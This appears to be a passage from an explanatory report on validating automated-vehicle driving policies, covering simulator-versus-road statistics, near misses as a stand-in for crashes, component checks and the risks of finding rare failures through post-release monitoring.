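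### When the road sample contains no failures

The check depends on near misses being fairly common. Suppose the assessor counts crashes instead, and neither the 500 road scenarios nor the 2,000 simulated ones contain any. The observed rates then agree exactly. If every possible crash rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true road rate is below 0.02 is now more than 99.99%. A simulator that could never produce a crash would therefore pass easily.

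Tightening the tolerance to one in a million would prevent this. But approving that crash-free simulator would then take about three million road scenarios without a crash, so the simulator would save no driving.

With only 500 road scenarios, a very large error in the simulator's crash rate can go unnoticed. If the simulator gives a rate of one in a million and the true rate on the road is one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that the road sample contains no crash.

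Near misses can stand in for crashes only if they predict crashes. European Commission research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested simple danger measures on SHRP2, a dataset of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning that it ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are useful for monitoring, but they don't establish how many of a learned policy's near misses end in a crash.

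The proportion of near misses that become crashes may differ between the simulator and the road. Suppose the policy has near misses in 3% of scenarios both in the simulator and on the road, but one near miss in 10,000 becomes a crash in the simulator and one in 1,000 does on the road. The near-miss rates match, but the crash rate on the road is ten times the simulated one. The 500 road scenarios would contain about 15 near misses and almost certainly no crash.

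An assessor can learn more by checking the simulator's components separately. Track tests can measure braking on wet surfaces, and recordings of traffic can show how hard drivers brake after cutting in. Engineers can also compare simulated camera images with real ones in glare. None of these checks requires waiting for a crash. They are good grounds for trusting the simulator in scenarios that combine measured conditions, though a combination may have effects that no separate check reveals. The checks also don't cover conditions that nobody thought to include.

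### Finding failures after release

The main argument for relying on a safety case and monitoring is that no fixed list of tests could represent every road and every kind of automated vehicle. A developer could also train a policy on a published list until it passed, without making it much safer in situations outside the list. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

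Monitoring also provides evidence that no test before release could. It shows how often scenarios occur around the automated car itself, and it can reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Waymo's crash record, for example, comes from years of service on public roads. In the United States, NHTSA already collects incident reports on automated driving systems, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) proposes to extend the scheme with changes.

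The objection is that the public then bears the risk of finding the rare failures. Suppose that a policy fails in one scenario in a million, and that each car meets ten scenarios an hour for ten hours a day (invented rates). If repairing the policy takes 30 days and the cars keep driving in the meantime, the average results are:

| Cars in the fleet | Days until the first failure | Further failures during the repair |
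|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 30 |

A small fleet limits the harm but takes longer to reveal the problem. An operator could suspend the service after the first failure, but would have to recognise it as more than an isolated accident. Under the SAE's proposed monitoring guidance, a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only on the basis of its frequency and severity. After a single failure in a million scenarios, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.025 to 5.6 per million, so the problem's frequency is almost unknown.

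Supporters of this approach can fairly reply that proving a low death rate before release would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and that releasing cars in stages keeps the early harm small. Near-miss reports can also reveal some problems before anybody gets hurt, especially failures that build up gradually, such as following too closely. But a neural network that handles thousands of cut-ins well may fail to brake in one without any such warning.
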